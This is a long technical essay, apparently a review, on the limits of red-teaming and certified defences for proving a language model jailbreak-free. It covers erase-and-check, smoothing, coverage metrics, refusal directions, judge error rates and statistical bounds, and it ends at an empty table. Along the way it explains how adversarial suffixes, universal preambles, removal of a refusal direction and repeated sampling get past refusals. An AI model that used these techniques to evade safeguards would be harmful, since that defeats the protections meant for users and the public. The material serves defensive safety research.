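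That makes 10,000 answers per prompt, whereas a red team often collects only one. The forced openings also exaggerate the danger, since a model sampled normally might almost never produce them. An ordinary user's risk depends on the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny even when a harmful branch exists. But for the strict version of claim A, one clean answer is weak evidence even at distance zero, that is, about the tested prompt itself.

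### What remains of the covering argument

The bound (1/ε)^d came from comparing volumes in a continuous ball. Prompts have no volume, so that comparison can't supply the exponent for them. Counting changed tokens gives another exponential bound, but only if each clean test covers every prompt within a known number of changes. The rewording study is evidence against assuming that a test covers even a few changes. If each test covers only the prompt tested, the only cover is the complete list of prompts.

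None of this makes claim A easier to establish. Testers who can't rely on neighbourhoods need more tests, 10^100 instead of 6 × 10^70 for prompts of 20 tokens. The difficulty now comes from logic rather than geometry. Answers to the tested prompts don't determine the answer to an untested one, and someone could deliberately build a model with a hidden trigger that works on a single prompt. Multiplying the length of a prompt by the width of an embedding and raising 2 to the result doesn't give the number of tests a red team needs, and the unexamined share of the embedding space doesn't measure the risk.

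### Checking a prompt with parts removed

Developers can also create neighbourhoods by adding a defence that forces certain groups of prompts to receive the same treatment, and then prove something about the whole group. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, *erase-and-check*, designed against attacks that add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. The certificate for strings added at the end works as follows.

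1. The developer chooses a filter, which is a model that labels a text as harmful or safe, and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d.
2. When a prompt arrives, the defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens.
3. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the defence labels the whole prompt harmful.
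4. Now suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and adds m tokens to the end, where m is no larger than d. When the defence erases m tokens, what remains is exactly P.
5. So if the filter labels P harmful, the defence catches P with any such ending.

If the filter has some randomness, the defence is at least as likely to catch the altered request as the filter is to catch P alone.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^100 possible endings of up to 20 tokens. One correct label on the plain request P covers all of them, without generating any attacks. The counting bound for Hamming distance does not apply here, because these prompts are a family that the defence is built to treat alike, not a ball around P.

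The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens only at the end, the defence calls the filter at most 21 times. If the tokens form one block that may sit anywhere in the prompt, the defence has to try erasing every block of up to d tokens, and the number of calls grows roughly as the length of the prompt times d. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the defence has to try erasing every subset of up to d tokens. For a 20-token request with six scattered tokens added, it may have to check up to 313,912 versions. With a small, fast filter on a single GPU, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

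More checks also mean more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if the filter clears every version. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the defence passed 97% of harmless prompts. Rejecting a prompt only if most versions look harmful would reduce false alarms, but Kumar and colleagues show that the guarantee would then cover endings of at most half the maximum erase length, or 10 tokens instead of 20.

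The certificate assumes, without testing, that the filter recognises the plain request. Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. The smaller filter, trained on 400 of these, caught all of the remaining 120. The requests were short and blunt, such as an instruction to write a guide to making a bomb. Llama 2 was also instructed to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, so a veiled request could pass before the attacker added anything. If an attacker rewords the request itself, the erased versions contain the new wording, so the filter never checks the original.

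The proof covers every possible ending, but the 92% was measured on a sample of requests. Testers can put a statistical guarantee on that kind of measurement too. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses labelled examples to certify a limit on how often a guardrail misses an attack, which is a version of claim B for the guardrail. The guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as those examples, so a change in the mix of attacks or users can invalidate it. It does not cover an *adaptive attacker*, who uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next prompt.

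### Voting over altered copies

*Randomised smoothing* is a defence that makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes the majority result. If two prompts differ in only a few places, many of their altered copies are identical, so the votes can't differ by much. This limits how quickly the vote changes with distance, even if the underlying model's output changes sharply between similar prompts.

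Cheng and colleagues use a version in which each copy keeps k of the prompt's N tokens, chosen at random, and hides the rest. If an attacker changes r tokens, the chance that a copy hides all of them is

C(N−r, k) / C(N, k).

If each copy keeps five of a prompt's 20 tokens, a single changed token is left out of 75% of the copies. Two changed tokens are both left out of 55%, and three are all left out of 40%. In the worst case, every copy that includes a changed token votes for the result the attacker wants, so a guarantee requires more than half the copies to leave out every changed token. Keeping a quarter of the prompt can therefore protect against at most two changed tokens.

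Keeping more of the prompt in each copy makes the model more useful but soon removes the guarantee. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies and could change the outcome of the vote by itself. Cheng and colleagues state their theorem with a looser condition than their proof supports, and the certified distances they report for 70% don't follow from the proof.

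The protection also decreases quickly with distance on easier tasks. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested a smoothed classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. It could certify 98.5% of articles with no changes allowed, 77.9% with two, 38.8% with four and 14.6% with five. Sorting news into four topics should be easier than safety filtering. Such certificates commonly take about 2,000 model runs per input.

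Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that makes the certification decision with a single run, but its guarantee holds only on average. In the experiments, the target was to wrongly approve at most 5% of future inputs, and the method certified fewer articles, only 4.5% of them at five insertions. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can alter inputs but doesn't control which ones arrive. The researchers suggest the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

 

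SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), applies the voting idea to jailbreaks. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the jailbreak string change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna models. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. They therefore replaced "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimated ε from attack data.

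In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example for Llama 2, the attack's fitted success rate after k changed characters is 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. The rate falls below 5% at k = 6, so a developer who accepts ε = 0.05 can use that value. But the curve levels off at 1.3%, so no k would work for a developer who wanted ε = 0.01. The curve also describes only one method of attack, and they note that a second method, which writes fluent prompts, would need a larger k.

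A more general result has the same gap. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, scramble each copy of a prompt and then repair it, for example by paraphrasing, before the model sees it. They prove that a vote over N copies refuses a jailbreak with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses a single copy with probability at least

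1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ε = 0.05, the model must refuse a single copy about 89% of the time if the defence uses ten copies, and 62% of the time if it uses 100. The vote amplifies an existing tendency to refuse. Testers have to measure whether a particular jailbreak leaves the model with that tendency, which they can't do for a jailbreak they haven't found.

Many jailbreaks are fluent text, such as a role-play, with the harmful content spread through the whole prompt, so there is no fragile string to disturb or remove. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested several defences, including SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, against 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts on six downloadable models. It found that the certificates' conditions fail for prompts like these, so the theorems, though still true, don't apply to them.

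A developer with access to the weights can sometimes prove more. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses an automated solver to prove that an edit removes a skill from a model, both for all token sequences and for a ball of nearby embeddings. This exact method works on simplified models, up to a transformer built from threshold gates, but not on standard transformers, whose attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. For one standard transformer, the paper instead certifies the edit by bounding the values that pass through the network.

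## Structure in language and in refusals: when the effective dimension is smaller

The figure of 10^100 counts every string of 20 tokens, and almost all of those strings are gibberish. People write text that follows grammar and keeps to a topic, so the prompts worth testing might form a much smaller set that testers could cover, even though they can't cover the full set. Reasonable ways of counting that smaller set give anything from 2,000 tests to 10^20.

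### Covers of low-dimensional sets

The *intrinsic dimension* of a set is the number of independent directions in which its points vary. A wire bent through a room is one-dimensional, although each point on it has three coordinates. Ten balls of radius 5 cm can cover a metre of wire, while a cubic metre of the room needs at least 1,910.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, work with a definition based on probability. A distribution has dimension k at a point if the probability of landing within a small distance r of that point shrinks like r^k. A covering bound follows by the same steps as for the ball, with probability in place of volume. Suppose every ball of radius r around a point of the set holds probability at least c × r^k. If we again pick points more than ε apart until no more fit, the balls of radius ε/2 around the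 N chosen points have probabilities that add up to at most 1. Therefore N × c × (ε/2)^k ≤ 1, or

N ≤ (1/c) × (2/ε)^k.

This has the form (C/ε)^k, and the number of coordinates does not appear in the exponent. A flat ten-dimensional disc of radius 1 in a space with 4,096 coordinates can be covered at ε = 1/2 with at most 9.8 million points. The full unit ball in that space needs at least 2^4,096 points, or about 10^1,233.

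### Measured dimensions of text

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points. In k dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^k, so the 20th-nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/k) times as far away as the 10th-nearest. That ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten. An estimator called GRIDE finds the k that best fits these ratios.

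In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran 20-token passages from three large text collections through five models. They recorded each layer's vector at the last token, the only token whose vector depends on the whole passage. The vectors had 4,096 coordinates, but their dimension, estimated with GRIDE, was on the order of 10. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they checked.

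Other methods give similar figures. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of a single text as a cloud of points and estimated its dimension from how the points connect at different scales. Most well-formed texts had a dimension between 5 and 15, with scientific prose around 8 and fiction around 10.5. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimated that three older sets of 300-dimensional word embeddings had intrinsic dimensions of about 10 to 30.

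For red-teaming, the most relevant measurement is the dimension of variations of one text, because a clean test has to cover rewordings of its prompt. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used small language models to generate thousands of variations of medical texts. The embeddings had 768 coordinates, but the variations of one text had an estimated dimension between 4 and 32, depending on the model and how much randomness it used. If these variations filled a ball with twice the radius that one clean test covers, a single request would need at least 1,024 tests at 10 dimensions and more than four billion at 32.

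### Why the estimates cannot serve as the exponent

Schulte and Rügamer give two reasons for distrusting these numbers. First, the usual estimators underestimate high dimensions, and the error grows with the true dimension. Second, the estimates rise through the early layers of almost every network that researchers have measured, though the true dimension can't rise there. Nearly all network layers are maps with a finite Lipschitz constant, at least for inputs of limited size, and such maps never raise the dimension of the data passing through them. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates instead reflect how evenly the data spread across directions.

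They also point out that the true dimension of any finite set of token sequences is zero, because below some distance a prompt has no neighbours. This doesn't make testing easy. With k = 0, the bound above becomes N ≤ 1/c, where c is the probability of the least likely prompt. If all 20-token prompts are equally likely, the bound is again 10^100. A small dimension helps only if it holds at the distance that one clean test covers, and testers don't know that distance.

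The scale at which dimension is estimated also matters in practice. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that passages ending in nouns had a higher estimated dimension than passages ending in prepositions. When they gave both groups 25 different final words and 400 passages per word, the order reversed. Passages with the same final word cluster together, so when there are 400 of them, a passage's 128 nearest neighbours all end in that word. An estimator that uses those neighbours measures how one word's representation varies with context. With only a few passages per word, it measures how different words are spread out.

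A red team could make the same mistake with 10,000 prompts built from 25 templates. If prompts from one template cluster together, the estimate would describe the variation within a template, and the team would learn nothing about how well its templates cover the space.

When Cheng, Doimo and colleagues shuffled the tokens in their text collections, the estimated dimension in the middle layers fell. There are far more shuffled passages than sensible ones, so a lower estimated dimension can go with a larger number of texts to test.

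### Counting typical prompts

Information theory gives a direct way to count texts. The *entropy* H of a text source is the average number of bits needed to record each token, given the tokens before it, and the source's *perplexity* is 2^H. At perplexity 10, the next token is as hard to guess as a fair draw from ten options.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a typical text of n tokens has a probability of about 2^(−Hn). Typical texts make up nearly all the probability, so there are about 2^(Hn) of them. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per flip. A hundred flips can come out in about 10^30 ways, but only about 10^14 of these sequences are typical.

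If prompts had a perplexity of 10, there would be about 10^20 typical prompts of 20 tokens, instead of 10^100 possible ones. The value of 10 is an assumption, chosen to give round numbers. At perplexity 5 there would be about 10^14 typical prompts, and at perplexity 20 about 10^26. The formula is only approximate for texts this short.

Even after a reduction by a factor of 10^80, there are too many prompts to test. A red team running 1,000 prompts a second would need about three billion years to try the remaining 10^20. The number of typical prompts also still grows tenfold with each token, reaching 10^40 at 40 tokens. The reduction does let testers cover somewhat longer prompts. In the 116 days the team would need to try every possible two-token prompt, it could try every typical ten-token prompt.

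Entropy and intrinsic dimension measure different things, even though both give a ten here. Pedashenko and colleagues found essentially no correlation between them after controlling for text length. Dimension depends on how a model's vectors are arranged, while entropy also depends on how many vocabulary items lie close to each vector. A passage with many possible synonyms has higher entropy, but its geometry is unchanged. A tester therefore can't use a low dimension to argue that there are few typical prompts.

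### A grid of known types

Testers can shrink the problem much further by treating all prompts of one type as equivalent. Suppose they list 50 harmful topics, 20 languages and 40 known types of rewriting, such as putting a request into a role-play or encoding it. If each combination of topic, language and rewriting type is a cell, there are 50 × 20 × 40 = 40,000 cells. Attackers often combine rewriting types, and the 780 possible pairs make 780,000 cells, or twice that if the order matters.

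These numbers are feasible, since the attack programs in the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made hundreds of thousands of attempts. Combinations of three rewriting types would need 9.88 million cells, and testing them would be expensive mainly because someone has to judge the answers.

Software testers have a method that needs fewer tests. We can number the topics from 0 to 49, the rewriting types from 0 to 39, and the languages from 0 to 19, then test each of the 2,000 combinations of topic and rewriting type in just one language. That language's number is the remainder after dividing the sum of the topic and rewriting-type numbers by 20. Across the 40 rewriting types, each topic appears in every language twice, and across the 50 topics, each rewriting type also appears in every language. The tests therefore include every pairing of topic with rewriting type, topic with language,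 and rewriting type with language. They would catch any failure that depends on only two of the three choices, such as a role-play that works in one language whatever the topic.

All of this assumes that one prompt can represent its whole cell. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, about one rewording in 180 flipped a refusal. If one in 180 prompts in a cell is a jailbreak, a single test misses the jailbreaks more than 99% of the time. Testers can send more prompts per cell, but this estimates the cell's failure rate, which supports claim B, not claim A.

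The grid also covers only the types on the list. A 41st rewriting type would add 1,000 single cells and 40,000 pairs, and until someone thinks of it, clean results in every existing cell are no evidence about it. Estimating how much the list leaves out is a separate statistical problem.

### Coverage measured inside the model

A grid depends on categories that people thought of. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to take the categories from the model instead. Their method needs access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer.

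1. Run 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, through the model and record the activations in its middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions along which these activations vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
3. Run the test suite through the model and measure how strongly each prompt activates each direction.
4. Compute six coverage scores. One is the share of the 64 directions that at least one test activates strongly. Another is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that some test activates together. A third divides the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and counts how many of them the tests reach.

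Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores on three models with about 7 billion parameters and repeated the main comparison on one with 13 billion. They started with a suite of plain harmful requests, added the same number of prompts of various kinds, and compared the change in coverage with the change in older scores based on individual neurons. The table gives the averages for the three smaller models on one of the two collections of harmful requests.

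| Prompts added to the suite | Change in the new scores | Change in the neuron scores |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| More harmful requests | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of harmful requests | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +2.7% | +43.3% |

The neuron scores rose most when the added prompts were useless for safety testing, so a red team that tried to maximise those scores would waste effort. The new scores put the four kinds in a sensible order, and rose by 52% on average when a suite of 100 prompts drew on ten categories of harm instead of two.

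But the scores are hard to interpret as a fraction of anything. For one suite on the model Vicuna, the share of pairs covered was 77%, 32% or 15%, depending on the threshold for counting a direction as active. On the model Qwen, the plain requests covered practically every pair before the researchers added any successful jailbreaks. The threshold was probably too low for Qwen, but the result shows that a suite can get a nearly full score and still leave out jailbreaks. Among the plain requests on Vicuna, a question about protecting user data from hackers added the most to pair coverage.

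The method shares the grid's main weakness, because its directions come from the calibration prompts. When none of a suite's harm categories appeared in the calibration set, its scores were 25% lower on average than those of a matching suite. Wei and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the scores measure specific safety concepts, but it also means that probing a kind of harm missing from the calibration set adds less to a suite's score.

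Wei and colleagues showed that their scores help testers pick useful prompts from a mixed pool that already contains successful attacks. They didn't test whether a suite with higher coverage leaves fewer failures for others to find, which is the question that matters for residual jailbreaks. To test this, researchers could build suites of equal size with high and low coverage, repair whatever each suite finds in its own copy of a model, and then give fresh attackers the same budget against each copy. If fewer attacks succeeded against the copy repaired with the high-coverage suite, coverage would be evidence about the failures that remain.

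*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts which models are most susceptible to jailbreaks. It places 82 models on a map with eight dimensions, where models are close together if they gave similar answers to the same prompts. With 50 prompts per model instead of 2,622, it identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. That result combined the map with each model's measured attack success rate on the same 50 prompts, and the measured rate carried 84% of the weight. The map was most useful with five prompts or fewer. Both the map and the measured rate were used to predict the success rate of attacks in a known collection, so they can save testers money but give them no information about attacks outside it.

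### How many dimensions refusal has

Refusals may have a simpler structure than text. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If refusal is one-dimensional, testers might seem to have only one dimension to cover.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of contrasting examples, then added or removed each set and checked whether the models refused. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and using more made little difference. But when an instruction told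 the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five directions did not reliably control its refusals.

Other studies find more than one direction even for safety. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found a four-dimensional cone of directions that each affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B, and apparently higher-dimensional cones in larger models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction left in place some refusals of other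 kinds, such as refusals of incomplete requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

These results are compatible because several different directions can each be used to turn refusal on or off. "One-dimensional" therefore describes an intervention that is enough to control refusals, not how the model represents them.

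Even if refusal were one-dimensional, with a single number deciding whether the model refused, testers wouldn't get a smaller cover. With access to the activations, they could read that number for every prompt they tried, but not for the prompts they hadn't tried. The harm score in the covering argument is also a single number, and the cover is still large because it has to cover the prompts being scored.

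### What attackers can do with the structure

Typical text is what users normally write, but attackers don't have to write it. Some attacks add strings of odd-looking tokens to a request, and these strings are far outside the typical set. Testers who covered all 10^20 typical prompts of 20 tokens would have covered only one in 10^80 of the possible prompts of that length.

Some evidence suggests that most people who try to jailbreak models stay within ordinary language. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million real conversations and analysed a sample of about 104,000. They compared jailbreak attempts with normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, compressibility and how well a language model could predict the text. The average effect size was 0.016 on a scale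 from −1 to 1, so, ignoring ties, a random jailbreak attempt scored higher than a random normal conversation about 51% of the time.

However, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automated scoring rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, so a polite request that produced working attack code would probably count as normal. They also warn that experts could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks, which ordinary users could then copy.

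A developer can force attackers back towards typical text by blocking improbable prompts. Suppose a filter rejects every 20-token prompt that a language model gives a probability below 10^−20, which corresponds to a perplexity above 10. At most 10^20 prompts can pass, because each has a probability of at least 10^−20 and the probabilities of all 20-token prompts add up to 1. The typical-set count then becomes a strict limit on how many different prompts can get through, though a fluent role-play could still be one of them. In practice the filter would have to be looser, because real users paste in code, names and mixtures of languages. At a perplexity threshold of 100, the limit rises to 10^40.

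Attackers can also benefit from structure without leaving ordinary language. If refusals of many different requests depend on the same few directions, then anything that shifts the activations far enough along those directions can stop the model from refusing many of them. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses whenever a certain number is above 0, and harmful requests give values between 1 and 3. A preamble that lowers the number by 4 brings all of them below 0, so it is a universal jailbreak. Someone who has the model's weights can remove the direction without using a preamble, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiments.

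The same property makes a universal jailbreak easy to recognise once testers try it. If a technique works on at least half of the requests in a class, the chance that it fails on all of ten random requests is at most one in 1,024. Ten requests are therefore usually enough to expose such a technique, however many requests the class contains. This reduces the number of requests to test but not the number of techniques, so testers still have to come up with the preamble.

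## Unequal weights: what a run of clean test prompts shows

A cover has to reach every part of the space, including prompts that nobody will ever send. Claim B does not have this requirement. It is an upper bound on the total weight of the prompts that fail, where a prompt's weight is the probability that the test distribution produces it. Testers can establish such a bound with far fewer prompts than a cover needs.

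### The rule of three

Let p be the *failure rate*, the chance that a single answer to a prompt drawn from the test distribution is harmful. Each answer is clean with probability 1 − p, so if testers draw n prompts independently and get one answer to each, all n answers are clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

If p were large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the run, we set its probability to 5%:

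(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n clean independent tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The bound is about 3% after a hundred clean tests and about three in a million after a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence typically means that if the true rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of passing every test. Concluding that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before testing.

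The formula doesn't depend on prompt length or on any dimension. There are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens and 10^500 of 100 tokens, and a million clean draws give the same bound for both. An untested region affects the failure rate only if prompts land there, and if they often did, some test prompts would probably have landed there too.

Whether three in a million is low enough depends on how many prompts the model receives. At a billion prompts a day from the same distribution, that rate allows up to 3,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean prompts, or three days' worth of traffic.

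One failure during testing raises the limit only moderately, to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. But developers usually repair what testers find, and the earlier results then describe a system that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raised this problem for ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A fix may introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in the fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure. Strictly, a developer who retrains a classifier after every jailbreak would have to restart the count each time.

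### Tests that are not independent

The private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. The rule of three would put the success rate for such submissions below 0.15%, but only if they were independent. Contestants reuse their own ideas and learn from their failures, so the submissions were probably worth fewer than 2,000 independent tests.

Test suites have the same problem when they contain many versions of the same request. Suppose a red team writes 1,000 wordings of each of 1,000 requests. If a model treats all the wordings of a request alike, the million prompts count as only 1,000 tests, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.0003%.

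Salako and Zhao use a model of dependence with two parameters, the failure rate p and the chance λ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n clean tests in a row is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n−1).

When λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula again gives (1 − p)^n. For small p and large n, it is close to e^(−n(1−λ)p), so the bound becomes 3/((1 − λ)n). If nine in ten failures are followed by another failure, a million clean tests give the same bound as 100,000 independent ones. If λ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − p, and the whole run is equivalent to a single test.

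Testers who are unsure whether their tests are independent can even lose confidence as clean results accumulate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this can happen to a cautious assessor whose other evidence is weak. As a toy example, suppose a tester is 95% sure that the tests are independent and the failure rate is one in 100,000. The tester gives the other 5% to the possibility that the failure rate is one in 1,000 and the test generator is producing near-copies, which all pass or fail together. The chance of a million clean results is one in 22,000 in the first case and 99.9% in the second. After seeing them, the tester should be more than 99.9% sure of the second case, which has the higher failure rate.

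### Failures the judge misses

If the judge recognises only a fraction η of failures, a test looks clean with probability 1 − ηp, and the same steps give a bound of 3/(ηn). The bound therefore doubles when the judge recognises only half the failures.

Recent measurements of η vary widely. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The suite's judge, a group of language models, missed 16.4% of the answers that people had labelled as violations. That makes η about 0.84 and raises the bound only from 3/n to 3.6/n.

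But the same judge flagged 37.9% of the answers that people had labelled safe. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, however safe the model was. On the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of answers to jailbreak prompts, so its error rates there must differ from those on the human-labelled answers, and the 16.4% may not apply there either. Testers need η for the answers they are judging, and they rarely have it.

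For a particular kind of attack, η may be close to zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small models and scored the answers with three judges. One attack, DeepInception, hides the request in a layered science-fiction story. A classifier found no successes in 150 attempts, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below 2%. A judge based on Qwen3 counted 56, or 37%.

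Attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic showed the opposite pattern. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases put their success rate at 96.0%, while the Qwen3 judge put it at 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed only translated the request back into English. They had no independent labels for each answer, so the study shows that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong.

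False alarms also interrupt runs that were really clean, and someone then has to review the flagged answers. The errors themselves don't make the bound too low, but a hurried reviewer who dismisses a real failure lowers η again. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) took answers that four public benchmarks had counted as jailbreaks and checked whether the steps were correct, relevant and in a workable order. On three of the four, between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes failed the check. Under this stricter standard, p measures only working instructions for an attack, which are rarer than broken refusals.

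If the judge never recognises a kind of failure, η is zero for that kind, and no amount of testing gives a bound.

### Prompts that users send

The bound applies to prompts from the test distribution. If no prompt is more than R times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most R times the rate in testing, since the weight of each failing prompt grows by at most that factor. With R = 1,000, a million clean tests bound the failure rate in use at 0.3%. If users send prompts that the testers could not have drawn, no finite R exists.

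Drawing the test prompts from real traffic solves this problem but leaves rare groups almost untested. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 comes from someone attempting a jailbreak. A million random prompts would include about ten of these, and even if none succeeded, the true success rate of such attempts could be as high as 30%. If the testers instead drew 10,000 prompts from jailbreak attempts alone and none succeeded, that limit would fall to 0.03%. They can test each group separately and combine the bounds, weighting each by the group's share of traffic. This works only while attackers keep sending the same mix of prompts, which someone searching for a jailbreak won't do.

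Users can also repeat a request. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests in plain wording, and the Qwen3 judge found no harmful answers on the first try. When the model answered each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The researchers also read the answers informally and put the share at about 42%. These results are compatible with the clean first run, because 50 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6% per answer. Even at 1% per answer, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

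The MLCommons benchmark shows how much the measured rate of unsafe answers depends on the choice of prompts and attacks. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. They sent each request in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, 11 of which counted towards the results. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

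Neither figure estimates how often any group of users would get an unsafe answer, and a different rule for selecting requests would have produced different rates from the same models. To choose the requests, the team ran about 12,000 candidates through 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. It then shortlisted those that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite. The team also tuned each attack to the settings that worked best on three trial models.

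The mix of attacks matters just as much. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format got them 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording each got them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Different weights for these categories could have put the benchmark's overall rate anywhere from 12% to 36%. In an earlier version, the rise was 19.8 percentage points instead of 7.57. But that version used different models, requests, attacks and judges, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller figure as evidence of safer models.

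Three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The design also limits what a perfect score would prove. If every attack were applied to every request, each model would receive 2,904 attack prompts. If a model answered all of them safely and the results were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.1%. If the results depended only on the request, there would be 264 independent tests and the bound would be 1.1%. If they depended only on the attack, there would be 11 tests and the bound would be 24%.

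### Certified limits for conversations

A measured rate is easier to interpret if the testers specify their distribution. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations, which can lead a model towards a harmful answer in small steps. Its method, C3LLM, bounds the chance that a conversation of five questions produces a dangerous answer.

1. Choose a harmful target, such as instructions for making a poison. The main experiments used 68 targets, 28 of them chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime.
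2. Have language models write milder questions related to the target, often about a relevant person or book, and keep 100 of them.
3. Link two questions if their embeddings have a similarity between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions are related without being near-duplicates.
4. Draw 50 conversations of five different questions according to a fixed random rule.
5. Have a judge, GPT-4o, decide whether any answer in a conversation reveals the target, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

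Four rules determined how questions were drawn. The first picked them at random and put a jailbreak text in front of each with a probability of 20%. The second followed the links from question to question, and the third did the same but had to end on a question close to the target. The fourth was adaptive, favouring questions closer to the target after the model answered and questions farther away after it refused.

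The table gives the median intervals for three models on the cybercrime targets.

| Rule | Nova Premier | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
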